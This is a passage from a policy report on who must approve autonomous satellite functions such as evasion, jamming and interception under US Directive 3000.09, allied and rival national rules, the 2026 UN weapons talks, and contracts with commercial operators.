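| Function | Does the directive apply? | Is senior review necessary? | Who else approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | No, if the satellite is unarmed | No | The acquisition executive for the software, and the operational chain of command for its use |
| Evasion | No, if the satellite is unarmed | No | The same, with Space Command deciding when its satellites may move |
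| Jamming | Yes | Usually not | The acquisition executive after tests and a legal review, then whoever holds the authority to jam |
| Interception | Yes | Yes, if the software selects the target and no exemption fits | The operational chain of command, up to the president if he has kept the authority |

The decision tree for the close approach only watches, warns and moves, so it needs no senior review. Its engineers must still follow a software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and teams must record which models they used to generate or test the software.

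Suppose an agent in the control centre drafts a new branch for the tree. The branch can command the thrusters, so a person would have to approve it before anyone uploads it. If an agent aboard the satellite drafts the branch while the link is down, nobody can approve it. A programme office might argue that the instruction governs how people develop software, and that a plan made in flight is an output of the software, not a change to it. That argument is reasonable for an agent that picks a burn within fixed limits, but much weaker for one that rewrites the conditions under which the satellite may fire its thrusters, because the new conditions remain in force afterwards.

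Arming the satellite also complicates approval of autonomous evasion. The exclusion is for unarmed platforms, so a satellite that carries a jammer doesn't qualify. The office can still argue that the collision-avoidance software is not a weapon because it applies no force. That argument fails if the same software chooses between moving and jamming, because a reviewer can't assess when it will jam without also assessing when it will move.

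The directive treats jamming as non-kinetic force, although lawyers doubt that jamming is a use of force under the UN Charter. Satellites without crews are objects, so a jammer aimed only at them is normally exempt from senior review. The only condition is that its use must comply with the Pentagon's separate directive on non-lethal weapons. Other methods, such as a microwave pulse that destroys a satellite's electronics, could also qualify. Such a pulse would be non-kinetic and would kill nobody, but it could be as provocative as a collision. Whether permanent damage of that kind counts as non-lethal depends on the non-lethal weapons directive.

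If the satellite sent the visiting spacecraft a false command instead of noise, it might be using a cyber capability. The directive would then not apply, even if the command permanently disabled the spacecraft. Two teams could achieve the same effect on the same spacecraft but follow different approval rules because they used different methods.

Whether an interception system needs senior review depends on whether an officer or the software selects the target. If an officer sees the track of one missile and orders the system to engage it, she has selected the target. The weapon is then semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, no matter how much software guides it afterwards. If the software may engage any missile that rises from a given region, it selects the targets itself, and the system needs senior review unless an exemption applies.

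Lawyers could argue that two of the exemptions apply. An interceptor that protects American bases might count as defending installations with people in them, since the weapon does not have to be at the same site. But this exemption covers only "local defense", which hardly describes a strike on a missile thousands of kilometres from its target. The exemption for defending autonomous or remotely piloted vehicles is a much better fit for a weapon that guards a satellite, if a satellite counts as a vehicle. Under that reading, the weapon could physically destroy an approaching spacecraft without any senior review.

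Both exemptions require operator supervision, which needs a working link. An office can't truthfully say that operators supervise a weapon meant to fire when they have lost contact. The definition refers to what designers intended, so a lawyer might still argue that a link that usually works is enough. A cautious reviewer would treat operation under jamming as a separate, unsupervised mode and send the weapon to senior review.

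### Strategy, orders and Space Command

Several recent policies push the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. Its January 2026 AI strategy aims to make the armed forces "AI-first", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). One of the strategy's main projects is a network of AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in June that human judgement would stay at the centre of every targeting decision. The strategy also created a board that can waive requirements not set by law, including senior review, which is required by a directive but has never been enacted by Congress.

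The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a related policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In early 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic, an American AI company, after the company refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Commanders therefore can't rely on a supplier's terms to limit what an agent does, so the limits have to come from the government's own rules and the system's engineering.

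According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the June memorandum speeds up adoption while making sure that systems in use are "robust, steerable, controllable" and leave clear lines of accountability. These words could support strict rules for a satellite that nobody can steer while its link is down, but only if the overdue update of the directive turns them into criteria that testers can measure.

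The main recent text in space policy is the December 2025 executive order *Ensuring American Space Superiority*. It calls for the ability to detect and counter threats from very low orbit out to the Moon, and for prototypes of new missile defences by 2028. These goals and deadlines add pressure to automate, but they do not give any software the authority to act.

The operational chain of command must still authorize the use of an approved weapon. In space, that chain runs through US Space Command, whose area of responsibility begins 100 km above sea level. Under the directive, the commander may not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption unless the senior officials approve. For example, General Whiting would need their approval to run an operator-supervised weapon unsupervised during a war.

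Congress has mostly asked for information. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025 requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international discussions have no agreed definition of such weapons. It is unclear whether a weapon that destroys only uncrewed satellites would count as lethal and so appear in the reports.

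A new command may also gain a say in approving autonomous functions. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be ready by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the office in charge can already recommend where the Pentagon invests in autonomy and is to develop a new way of buying it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders have since set near-term deadlines. Section 917 of the Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 would create a similar command with its own budget and authority over operational tests. The plans concentrate on uncrewed systems such as drones. If they came to include satellites, a Space Force programme could have to satisfy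 another headquarters or gain a faster route to approval.

### Weapons in orbit, active protection and interceptors

The Space Force's *SecAF announces on-orbit space control weapons* (2026) reports on a keynote address that the Secretary of the Air Force, Troy Meink, gave on 14 September 2026. *Space control* is the military term for protecting one's own use of space and denying it to an enemy. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but not conventional weapons.

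Officials have not described the weapons, so outsiders cannot tell which approvals they needed. A jammer would probably have been exempt, as would an interceptor that strikes only satellites an officer has chosen. A weapon that selects its own targets and physically attacks them would probably have needed both senior reviews. The assurance that a human is always in the loop applies to the whole department, so it should cover these weapons. It does not specify whether an operator must approve each use or may approve a class of targets in advance, or what the weapons do when they lose contact.

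Space Command officials have also spoken of active protection aboard satellites. The phrase could cover anything from decoys to a small interceptor, and the approval route would depend on which was meant. Decoys and evasive burns would raise few questions under the directive. An onboard weapon would depend on the exemption for defending vehicles, which requires that an operator can still intervene. The details of human control matter most in this programme, because an attacker has every reason to jam the link to the operator first. Officials have not said publicly whether such protection could use force without that link.

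Golden Dome's space-based interceptors are meant to hit missiles in the boost phase. President Trump ordered their development in January 2025, and the Space Force made its first prototype awards in November 2025 without naming the companies. It is not publicly settled how much of the decision to fire would be handled by software, and it is not known whether the interceptors have had a senior review. Early prototypes may not need one yet, because the first review comes only before formal development.

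An officer could supervise an interceptor by having the power to call it off after launch, rather than by approving the launch. In the earlier illustration of a three-minute boost phase, the officer had 35 seconds to decide and the interceptor then flew for 100. If software launched the interceptor as soon as it had a track on the missile, the officer would have those 100 seconds to call it off. That would fit the directive's definition of operator supervision, provided that the interceptor could receive the command and turn away in time. Some interceptors would be wasted, and another state might see the launches and misread them.

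A rocket carrying a satellite or astronauts can look much like a missile during its first minutes of flight. Advance notice of launches would remove most of the doubt, but some states do not give it reliably. The defensive exemptions cover only weapons that engage objects rather than people, so an office that wanted to use an exemption would have to show how its system avoids rockets with people aboard.

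### Is the route too slow?

An autonomous weapon needs six signatures from four officials, with a legal review at each stage, and a substantial software change restarts the process. The directive sets no deadline for a decision. Supporters of faster approval can argue that a state updating its satellites every month could change its tactics several times while an American programme waits for approval.

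The Pentagon has changed how it approves counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 under which commanders weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the necessary information. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and a request that gets no answer within 30 days goes to the secretary's front office. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials can give interim approvals with conditions or time limits.

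Some of this would work well for satellites. A deadline and a signed refusal would add little work, and an interim approval resembles the short-lived orders that suit low-consequence decisions. The rule that one service must accept another's test results would be harder to apply to satellites. A counter-drone system may do much the same job at two bases, but a satellite's responses depend on its orbit, nearby objects and the older software on board.

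There is little evidence that senior review itself causes delay. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed such a review, according to Breaking Defense. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process. Without a list of cases and dates, outsiders cannot measure how long a review takes. Programme offices may have avoided autonomous designs because they feared the review, and no record would show this. But the delays that the Space Force has acknowledged in its R2C2 control software came from old ground systems, so faster approval would not have prevented them.

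Collision avoidance and evasion by an unarmed satellite do not require senior review, and neither does most jamming. The complaint about speed therefore applies mainly to weapons that physically strike targets chosen by software, where mistakes are hardest to undo.

### What the route misses

The directive sorts weapons by how they work and whether they endanger people. In orbit, an action can start a war without endangering anyone directly. A commander could set an unsupervised jammer to disrupt any unidentified spacecraft that came within 25 km, and no official above the programme's own chain would have to review the design. Lawyers would still have to review whether the weapon was lawful, which matters because peacetime jamming is hard to justify, but their review would not cover whether a lawful action was worth the risk.

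*Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the AI-enabled kill chain, the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as a weapon system in its own right. Under the current text, an agent in a ground control centre that recommends which satellite to jam may not be part of any weapon. If an officer accepts its recommendation in ten seconds, the officer has formally selected the target, and the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous.

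CSIS's proposal would close that gap but would also bring many advisory tools into a process that depends on a few senior officials. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tighter definitions within the existing structure, because people already confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "agentic warfare". For satellites, a narrower change might be more effective. The directive could require senior review for any function that lets software choose to disable another state's spacecraft, by any method. This would cover a microwave weapon or a false command but leave a temporary jammer on the quicker route.

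These rules also depend on staff to apply them. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four reported that their requirements did not match the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The division that helps teach staff about the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest.

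Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, also stressed that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding instructions. Weapons under Directive 3000.09 face a stricter standard, because the senior officials have to verify that monitoring is in place before fielding. They do not make this check for an exempt jammer or an unarmed satellite, so the customer has to write the monitoring into its own plans.

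A programme office that is unsure whether its weapon needs senior review can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which includes lawyers, testers and officers from the Joint Staff. The group can also help to identify problems before the senior officials meet. It advises only when a military service, Special Operations Command or a defence agency asks, so an office that wrongly decides its weapon is exempt may never hear from the group.

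## How other governments and the United Nations approach authorisation

The United States publishes which officials must approve an autonomous weapon. Few other governments publish anything as exact, so a company that sells satellite software abroad, or a commander whose satellite carries an ally's equipment, has to work out the procedure from AI policies, space doctrine and statements at the United Nations. What matters for each government is who approves the system, which decisions stay with a person, whether the rules mention space, and how much is public.

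### The United Kingdom

The main British text is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It is mandatory for every defence project that includes AI, so it covers satellites, although it has no section on them.

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, whatever software they use, while JSP 936 applies to any use of AI. JSP 936 would therefore cover an unarmed British satellite that used a neural network to choose evasive burns, but the directive would not cover a similar American satellite. JSP 936 might not cover the fixed decision tree for the close approach. British policy describes AI as technologies that let machines do tasks that normally need human or biological intelligence, especially when the machines learn from data, and the tree's eight yes-or-no checks do not learn from data. A jammer that ran on such a tree could count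 as an autonomous weapon under the American directive but not as AI under British policy. British lawyers would still have to review it under Article 36.

Each project's ethical risk assessment determines the level of approval it needs, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Implementing dependable AI in defence*. *The UK's AI Principles*, an online guide for project teams, mentions "tiered referral levels", so riskier projects presumably go to more senior people. The assessment toolkit is in the second part of JSP 936, which the public cannot read, according to the same guide's *Supporting Resources*. A company therefore has to ask its contact in the ministry how a satellite would rate.

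Ethical risk also differs from the risk of escalation. The ministry's five principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. An assessor who followed them carefully could rate a close inspection of another state's satellite as low-risk because it harms nobody. A diplomat would worry about that inspection far more than about a biased personnel database. A British team should therefore assess escalation separately.

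Each major organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence now has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Burges Salmon describes these officers as accountable for carrying out AI ethics and compliance work in their organisations, but that doesn't make them answerable for a satellite's particular evasive burn. The ministry's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) stated that AI in defence had "no single overall owner". The director general who owns JSP 936 is responsible for the document but doesn't own the risk of every system that follows it. The delegation order therefore still has to name a commander who is answerable for the burn.

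Under JSP 936, compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does, and the document contains no list of acceptable or unacceptable systems. The ministry accepts that some ideas might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks that most could comply after changes. It requires "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context, and a team may provide that control through the wider system as well as the software. For the communications satellite, the team could point to the commander's order, its expiry time, the runtime guard and the backup receiver. This flexibility suits a spacecraft that may lose its link, but it leaves "meaningful" about as open to argument as "appropriate" is in the American directive.

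The cover note to JSP 936 describes it as an "ideal end state". Under the note, teams that cannot yet meet a requirement must understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. A supplier that claims to follow JSP 936 may therefore have only such a plan, so a reviewer should ask for the list of unmet requirements. The ministry must review the document at least every two years. The November 2024 version was due for review by November 2026, so an applicant should check which version applies.

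*UK Space Power*, the British space doctrine that the Ministry of Defence published in 2022, is separate from JSP 936, the ministry's policy on artificial intelligence. It covers how the armed forces monitor space, protect satellites and contest an opponent's use of orbit. Like its American counterpart, it is guidance, not an order. A team working on Skynet, the geostationary satellites that carry British military communications, would use JSP 936 to show that the software was dependable, then use doctrine and rules of engagement to decide whether the software could be allowed to move a satellite.

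### France, Germany and Japan

French policy has the most useful test for an agent that writes its own rules. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it described as able to change their own rules of operation without a human assessment of the situation. It accepted lethal weapons with some autonomous functions, provided that commanders set their limits. By analogy, it would be acceptable for an agent to pick a burn within a fixed limit, but not to write a new branch while the link is down. The committee's opinion covers lethal weapons, so it doesn't govern an unarmed satellite, but a contract could borrow the distinction.

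France's 2019 space defence strategy foresees active defence of French satellites. The president heads the armed forces and a space command runs military operations in orbit, but neither the strategy nor the ethics opinion specifies who may authorise software to act there.

In Germany, a steering group in the defence ministry reviews new weapons and methods of warfare for compliance with international law. Its findings are not public. The government adopted its first space security strategy in November 2025. At the UN, Germany and France have backed a two-tier approach that would ban autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulate the rest. It is debatable whether a jammed satellite operates "completely outside" control, and a commander who had set its limits and an expiry time could reasonably argue that it does not.

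Japan comes closest to having a published procedure for sorting projects by risk. Its defence ministry's 2025 guidelines for developing equipment with AI divide projects into high and low risk, according to how much the AI's output influences destructive power. High-risk projects go through a legal and policy review, then a technical one. The ministry will not develop a fully autonomous lethal weapon. A satellite that takes evasive action destroys nothing, so it would probably count as low-risk. Jamming is harder to classify because it stops a satellite from working without destroying it. Japan issued separate guidelines on defending the space domain a month after the AI guidelines.

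Britain and Japan thus cover AI and space in separate documents. The AI documents deal with dependable software and human control, while the space documents deal with threats and military tasks in orbit. An officer who wants to know whether software may order a satellite to move has to combine the two. The UN's work is divided in the same way.

### NATO

NATO does not approve its members' satellites. Its space policy states that the alliance does not aim to become an autonomous space actor, and it relies on what members provide. Its main contribution is the six principles for using AI that it adopted in 2021. The hardest for a satellite to meet is *governability*, the principle that people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. People cannot do this while the command link is down, and the nearest substitute is the expiry time on the satellite's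 order.

NATO members agreed in 2021 that an attack in space could lead them to invoke Article 5, the alliance's mutual-defence clause, with the North Atlantic Council deciding case by case. One member's software could therefore provoke an incident that draws in all the others, even though they have no vote on whether that software may act.

### China, Russia and India

China's official position is narrower than its support for a ban suggests. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China listed five features of unacceptable autonomous weapons: they are lethal, act without human control throughout, cannot be stopped, have indiscriminate effects, and learn in ways people don't expect. Analysts usually take this to mean that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five. On that reading, a developer could avoid the ban by adding a working stop command. The close-approach tree has at most the second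 feature, since no person controls it while the link is down.

China's Central Military Commission commands the armed forces, but the country publishes no approval procedure comparable to the American one. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI shapes most military functions, as on the horizon. Officers have since written about it at length, some expecting machines to outpace human decisions and others insisting that people keep command. Their articles are evidence of a debate within the armed forces, not of what a satellite is allowed to do. Research projects such as the Air Target Agent System, which analyses images, provide even less evidence about authority.

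At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. He accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but said that states should decide the forms and methods of that control themselves. A Russian commander could therefore call pre-authorisation, a veto window or direct approval "human control" without departing from the official position.

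India also considers a binding treaty on autonomous weapons premature, and it voted against the General Assembly's 2023 resolution on the subject. This position leaves the approval of a satellite to national procedures.

### What the weapons talks agreed in 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) limits particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. An expert group under the convention met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted "elements of an instrument" by consensus on 4 September. The text is not binding, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

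The group characterised a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that it must be able to do so "in a way that results in loss of life". According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the final day, the chair said that the test is what a system can do, not its purpose or main function. An interceptor meant for uncrewed satellites might therefore count as lethal if it could also hit a crewed spacecraft.

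The chair also made the same distinction as Directive 3000.09, between a specific group of targets that people have identified and a category from which the weapon picks its own targets. A weapon that could engage "any unidentified spacecraft within 25 km" would therefore count as autonomous under both texts.

An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), said that states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It also said that they should prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, and make sure that someone can deactivate it in time or that it deactivates itself. The one-burn limit and the expiry time in the close-approach order are similar restrictions, but an agent that wrote new branches during a jam would conflict with the draft's measures.

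The final text is weaker. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on removing references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Omitting design matters especially for satellites, because their hardware is hard to change in orbit.

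Türkiye stated for the record that it understands the text to allow a weapon to perform autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised in advance, "including for self-protection and navigation". That describes the evasive burn well, but other states are free to reject Türkiye's interpretation.

The Convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts may recommend whether the instrument should be binding. By September, 70 of the Convention's 128 parties had supported moving to treaty negotiations, but the Convention works by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of binding commitments.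 The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference did not agree a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

### Between the weapons talks and the space talks

A satellite that moves out of the way doesn't engage a target, so the weapons text doesn't cover it. The text may cover a jamming satellite if jamming can kill people, for example by cutting off aircraft navigation, but it is unclear whether "results in loss of life" includes such indirect deaths. The text wouldn't cover most peacetime jamming anyway, because the Convention applies to armed conflict.

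An inspection satellite is not itself a weapon, but it could become part of one. EJIL: Talk! points out that the phrase "operating together" is looser than the earlier "functionally integrated". In a network, one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and a third machine strike it, and these roles can change from hour to hour. An inspection satellite that passed its measurements to a lethal interceptor might count as a component, and states bound by Article 36 might then have to review it. The same satellite would not count if it were only taking pictures for a catalogue.

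Few people at the weapons talks seem to have considered weapons in orbit. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes a field manual that applies the law of armed conflict to realistic uses of autonomous weapons. It lists scenarios in the air, on land and at sea, but none in space.

The UN discusses space weapons in a separate working group on preventing an arms race in outer space, which is due to run until 2028. Its members have long disagreed about whether to control hardware or behaviour. Russia and China have proposed a treaty against weapons in orbit, defining them as objects made or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt others. Britain led a 2020 resolution that moved attention towards responsible behaviour. An earlier expert group agreed a report on the main components of a binding instrument in August 2024, according to the South China Morning Post, but a treaty is still a long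 way off.

Neither approach to space weapons depends on whether a person or a program selected the action. A device built to jam satellites is a weapon under the Russian and Chinese draft whoever or whatever switches it on, and flying dangerously close to another satellite is equally irresponsible with a pilot or an agent in control. The weapons experts did focus on who selects the target, but only for lethal systems. The diplomats who deal with autonomy therefore mostly leave out harmless-looking satellites, while a separate group deals with satellites and mostly leaves out autonomy. The two groups have different mandates and often different staff, and a state that dislikes a proposal in one can say that it belongs in the other.

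Two voluntary efforts cover more. One is the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed since 2023. It applies to military AI in general and to systems that work without human intervention once activated, so it covers the communications satellite's tree. It says senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences, including uses other than weapons. Neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

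The REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which began in The Hague in 2023, also cover uses of AI beyond weapons. Support has declined. At the 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of 85 countries endorsed the closing document. The United States and China were not among them.

| Process | A satellite that moves | One that jams | One that inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW expert text, 2026 | No | Only in armed conflict, and only if jamming counts as able to kill | Only as part of a lethal system |
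| UN working group on space | Open to discussion | Open to discussion | Open to discussion |
| US-led declaration | Yes, but not binding | Yes, but not binding | Yes, but not binding |
| REAIM documents | Yes, if it uses AI, but not binding | Yes, if it uses AI, but not binding | Yes, if it uses AI, but not binding |

### A treaty, notice of approaches or national review

Supporters of a binding rule want the same limit to apply to everyone. Austria's delegate warned at the preparatory meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law, and said that another round of discussion would settle nothing. The ICRC would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Its working paper for the talks (ICRC, 2026) proposes limiting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military "by nature". This would have a large effect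 in orbit, because a missile-warning satellite is military by nature, but a commercial satellite that carries army traffic is military only by use. Under the proposal, software could not select the commercial satellite as a target, even where the law of armed conflict would let an officer do so.

Verification is the main practical objection to a treaty. An inspector could read a satellite's code before launch, but its operators could upload a different version a month later. A treaty that covered only lethal weapons would also exclude most of the satellite actions discussed here. To cover them, negotiators would have to regulate acts that other states can observe, such as disabling a spacecraft, or accept that they cannot check whether a person or the software chose the action.

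Notice of close approaches would be easier to observe. States could agree to announce any planned approach within, say, 50 km of another state's satellite, giving a time and a telephone number. In the earlier example of a million approaches, of which 100 were hostile, only about one in a hundred of the detector's alarms was correct. Suppose operators announced nine in ten of the harmless approaches and attackers announced none. That would leave 99,990 harmless and 100 hostile approaches unannounced. For these, the same detector would raise about 1,100 alarms, of which 99, or 9%, would be correct.

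There would be far fewer alarms, though most would still be false. An attacker could give notice too, so the satellite should keep watching an announced visitor. Intelligence agencies would object, because an inspection is less useful if its target knows when to switch off its transmitters. A voluntary rule would bind nobody, but a state that usually gave notice would have to explain any approach it had not announced.

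The United States and Russia favour national guidelines over binding international rules. Their position has practical merit because a government can change its own rules in months, knows how its satellites work, and need not reveal the satellites' weaknesses to a foreign inspector. Officials also specify human control and carry out legal reviews during procurement, as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute noted at the 2026 expert sessions.

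But a national review examines one program at a time. Suppose one state approves software that moves its satellite away from any other satellite that comes within 25 km, and another state approves software that keeps an inspection satellite 20 km from the satellite it is inspecting. When the two meet, the first moves away and the second follows, until one uses up its permitted burns or an officer intervenes. Neither government would have tested this encounter, because neither had seen the other's software.

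National review is necessary in any case, because somebody has to check the software before launch. Of the international measures, notice would help the communications satellite soonest, because it would give the tree another condition to check and states could adopt it without first agreeing on what autonomy means. The case for a binding rule is stronger for software that may disable another state's spacecraft, because having a telephone number to call would help little there and a mistake could start a war.

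### The four questions side by side

| | Who approves | What stays with a person | Does it name space? | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A level that depends on the ethical risk assessment, then the operational commander | Meaningful human control, in a form that suits the context | Only in separate doctrine | The AI directive and the doctrine, but not the risk toolkit |
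| France | No detailed public procedure for software in orbit | Changes to a lethal weapon's rules of operation | Yes, in the 2019 space defence strategy | The strategy and the ethics opinion |
| Germany | A ministry group reviews legality; the rest is unclear | Control over weapons, which must not operate completely outside it | Yes, in the 2025 space security strategy | The strategy, but not the weapon reviews |
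| Japan | The defence ministry, with extra reviews for high-risk projects | Control over lethal weapons | Only in separate space guidelines | Both sets of guidelines |
| NATO | Each member, for its own satellites | The ability to disengage or deactivate a system | Only in a separate space policy | The policy and a summary of the AI principles |
| China | No public procedure | Control over at least part of a lethal weapon's operation | Not in its 2022 paper on autonomous weapons | UN papers and defence white papers |
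| Russia | No detailed public procedure | Human control in whatever form the state chooses | Not in its 2026 statement on autonomous weapons | Statements at the UN |

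## Handing the system to a military customer and supervising it

National approval rules are mostly written for satellites that an armed force controls, but often a company flies the satellite for the force, or owns it and sells only images or bandwidth. The contract then determines who can change a threshold, and a commander's order may not bind the company's operator.

### Three ways to divide authority

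In the simplest arrangement, the military owns and operates the satellite. Poland ordered three radar satellites in May 2025 from ICEYE, a company founded in Finland, and its armed forces took over the system a year later, according to Fronda.pl's *Moskwa bierze na celownik satelity ICEYE*.

In the second arrangement, a company operates a satellite for the force. In 2022 a Ukrainian charity bought the country's military exclusive use of one ICEYE satellite, which ICEYE continued to operate. Until then, according to Gazeta.pl's *Polak, którego satelity dają ogromną przewagę Ukrainie*, Ukraine had ordered images like any other customer and sometimes had to wait while the satellites served others. Those earlier orders are an example of the third arrangement, in which the force buys a service from a fleet it shares with civilian users.

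| | Force owns and operates | Company operates for the force | Force buys a shared service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may set the thresholds | The named commander | The named commander, through the contract | The company, within its licence and contracts |
| Who may override them | The force's duty officer | The duty officer, or the company's operator in an agreed list of emergencies | The company, or a customer whose contract gives it that right |
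| Who answers for a wrong action | The commander, and the supplier for defects | The commander for what she delegated, and the company for departing from it | The company for the action, and the commander for depending on the service |

These are sensible defaults that a contract can change. Regardless of the contract, a state remains responsible to other states for its companies' activities in space.

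The second arrangement needs the most careful drafting. Suppose the company's night operator sees signs of a leaking thruster and wants to disable the evasive burn. A contract might allow the company to make the system "more cautious" without asking, but it would be unclear whether this covers disabling the burn, which protects the thruster but leaves the satellite in the path of an approaching object. The contract should name each change the company may make alone and how soon it must tell the military customer.

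A customer of a shared fleet usually has little say over the fleet's thresholds, though a large customer can negotiate. When Ukraine's defence ministry signed a memorandum with ICEYE in July 2024, reports said the company would limit its satellites' work over Ukrainian territory, according to *Гендиректор ICEYE розповів, як продав супутник Кирилу Буданову*.

### Military decisions that look like network settings

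A company can make military decisions even if it never fires a thruster for a customer. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* lists bandwidth priorities, geofencing (switching a service on or off by location), rules for releasing images, and rules for slowing data traffic. Engineers treat all of these as configuration, but in a crisis these settings determine which unit stays connected and who sees an image first.

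The Space Review's *Golden domes, fragile firms* adds that software tuned only for efficiency can produce results that look political. Suppose two terminals share one second of a satellite's transmission time. A civilian terminal can receive 50 megabits in that second, but an army terminal can receive only 5 because of jamming. Splitting the second equally delivers 27.5 megabits in total, while giving it all to the civilian terminal delivers 50. A program told to maximise total traffic will therefore cut off the army terminal, even if it has no rule that disfavours military users.

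Guaranteeing the army 2 megabits would take 40% of the time and reduce the civilian's share from 50 megabits to 30. Because someone has to bear that loss, *Decisions without deciders* recommends agreeing on priority tiers in peacetime and compensating commercial users who lose service. It also recommends naming an authority who can order, override and answer for such decisions in an emergency. *Golden domes, fragile firms* suggests selling two grades of service, one with explicit human control and a crisis plan, and a cheaper one without guarantees.

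Both articles warn about automatic allocation, but neither documents a crisis in which a learned model cut off a military user. In the best recent case of a cutoff, people apparently made the decision. On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian forces found that Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink service, no longer kept fast-moving drones connected. Hindustan Times' *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes a cap on the speed at which Ukrainian equipment could stay connected, which made some attack and interceptor drones virtually useless.

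Accounts conflict on who ordered the cap. Sources for The Wall Street Journal and for CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* named Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX. Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, traced the order to the White House. Musk said the US military and ultimately the president decided any limits. Defense Secretary Hegseth said the Pentagon had issued no directive and that the terms of service left such choices to Starlink. President Trump said he would like to find out who ordered the cap.

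A speed limit in a network's settings had restricted air defence, and officials could not agree on who was responsible for it. A record of the order and the authority behind it would be as useful here as in a case involving AI. A customer also has to consider that the supplier's government may put pressure on the supplier. According to an interviewer in Rzeczpospolita's *Nagle się okazało, że nasze zdjęcia zmieniają przebieg działań wojennych* (2025), the American company Maxar stopped supplying Ukraine with images in 2025 and suggested that the US government had pressed it to do so.

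### Cosmos 2612 and ICEYE-X36

In October 2026 the Russian military satellite Cosmos 2612 closed in on ICEYE-X36, a commercial radar satellite on the American register. Russia had launched Cosmos 2612 with several other satellites in April, and by late May four of them had moved into the orbital plane of ICEYE-X36, according to RUSI's *Checkmate?* (2026). Rafal Modrzewski, ICEYE's chief executive, told Reuters that the company later moved its satellite and the Russians manoeuvred again (Arab News' *Russian satellite activity raises concerns for Starlink, German space commander says*). In the same report, Slingshot's chief scientist suggested that the May approach might have been meant to surveil the satellite, prepare for later interference or show capability.

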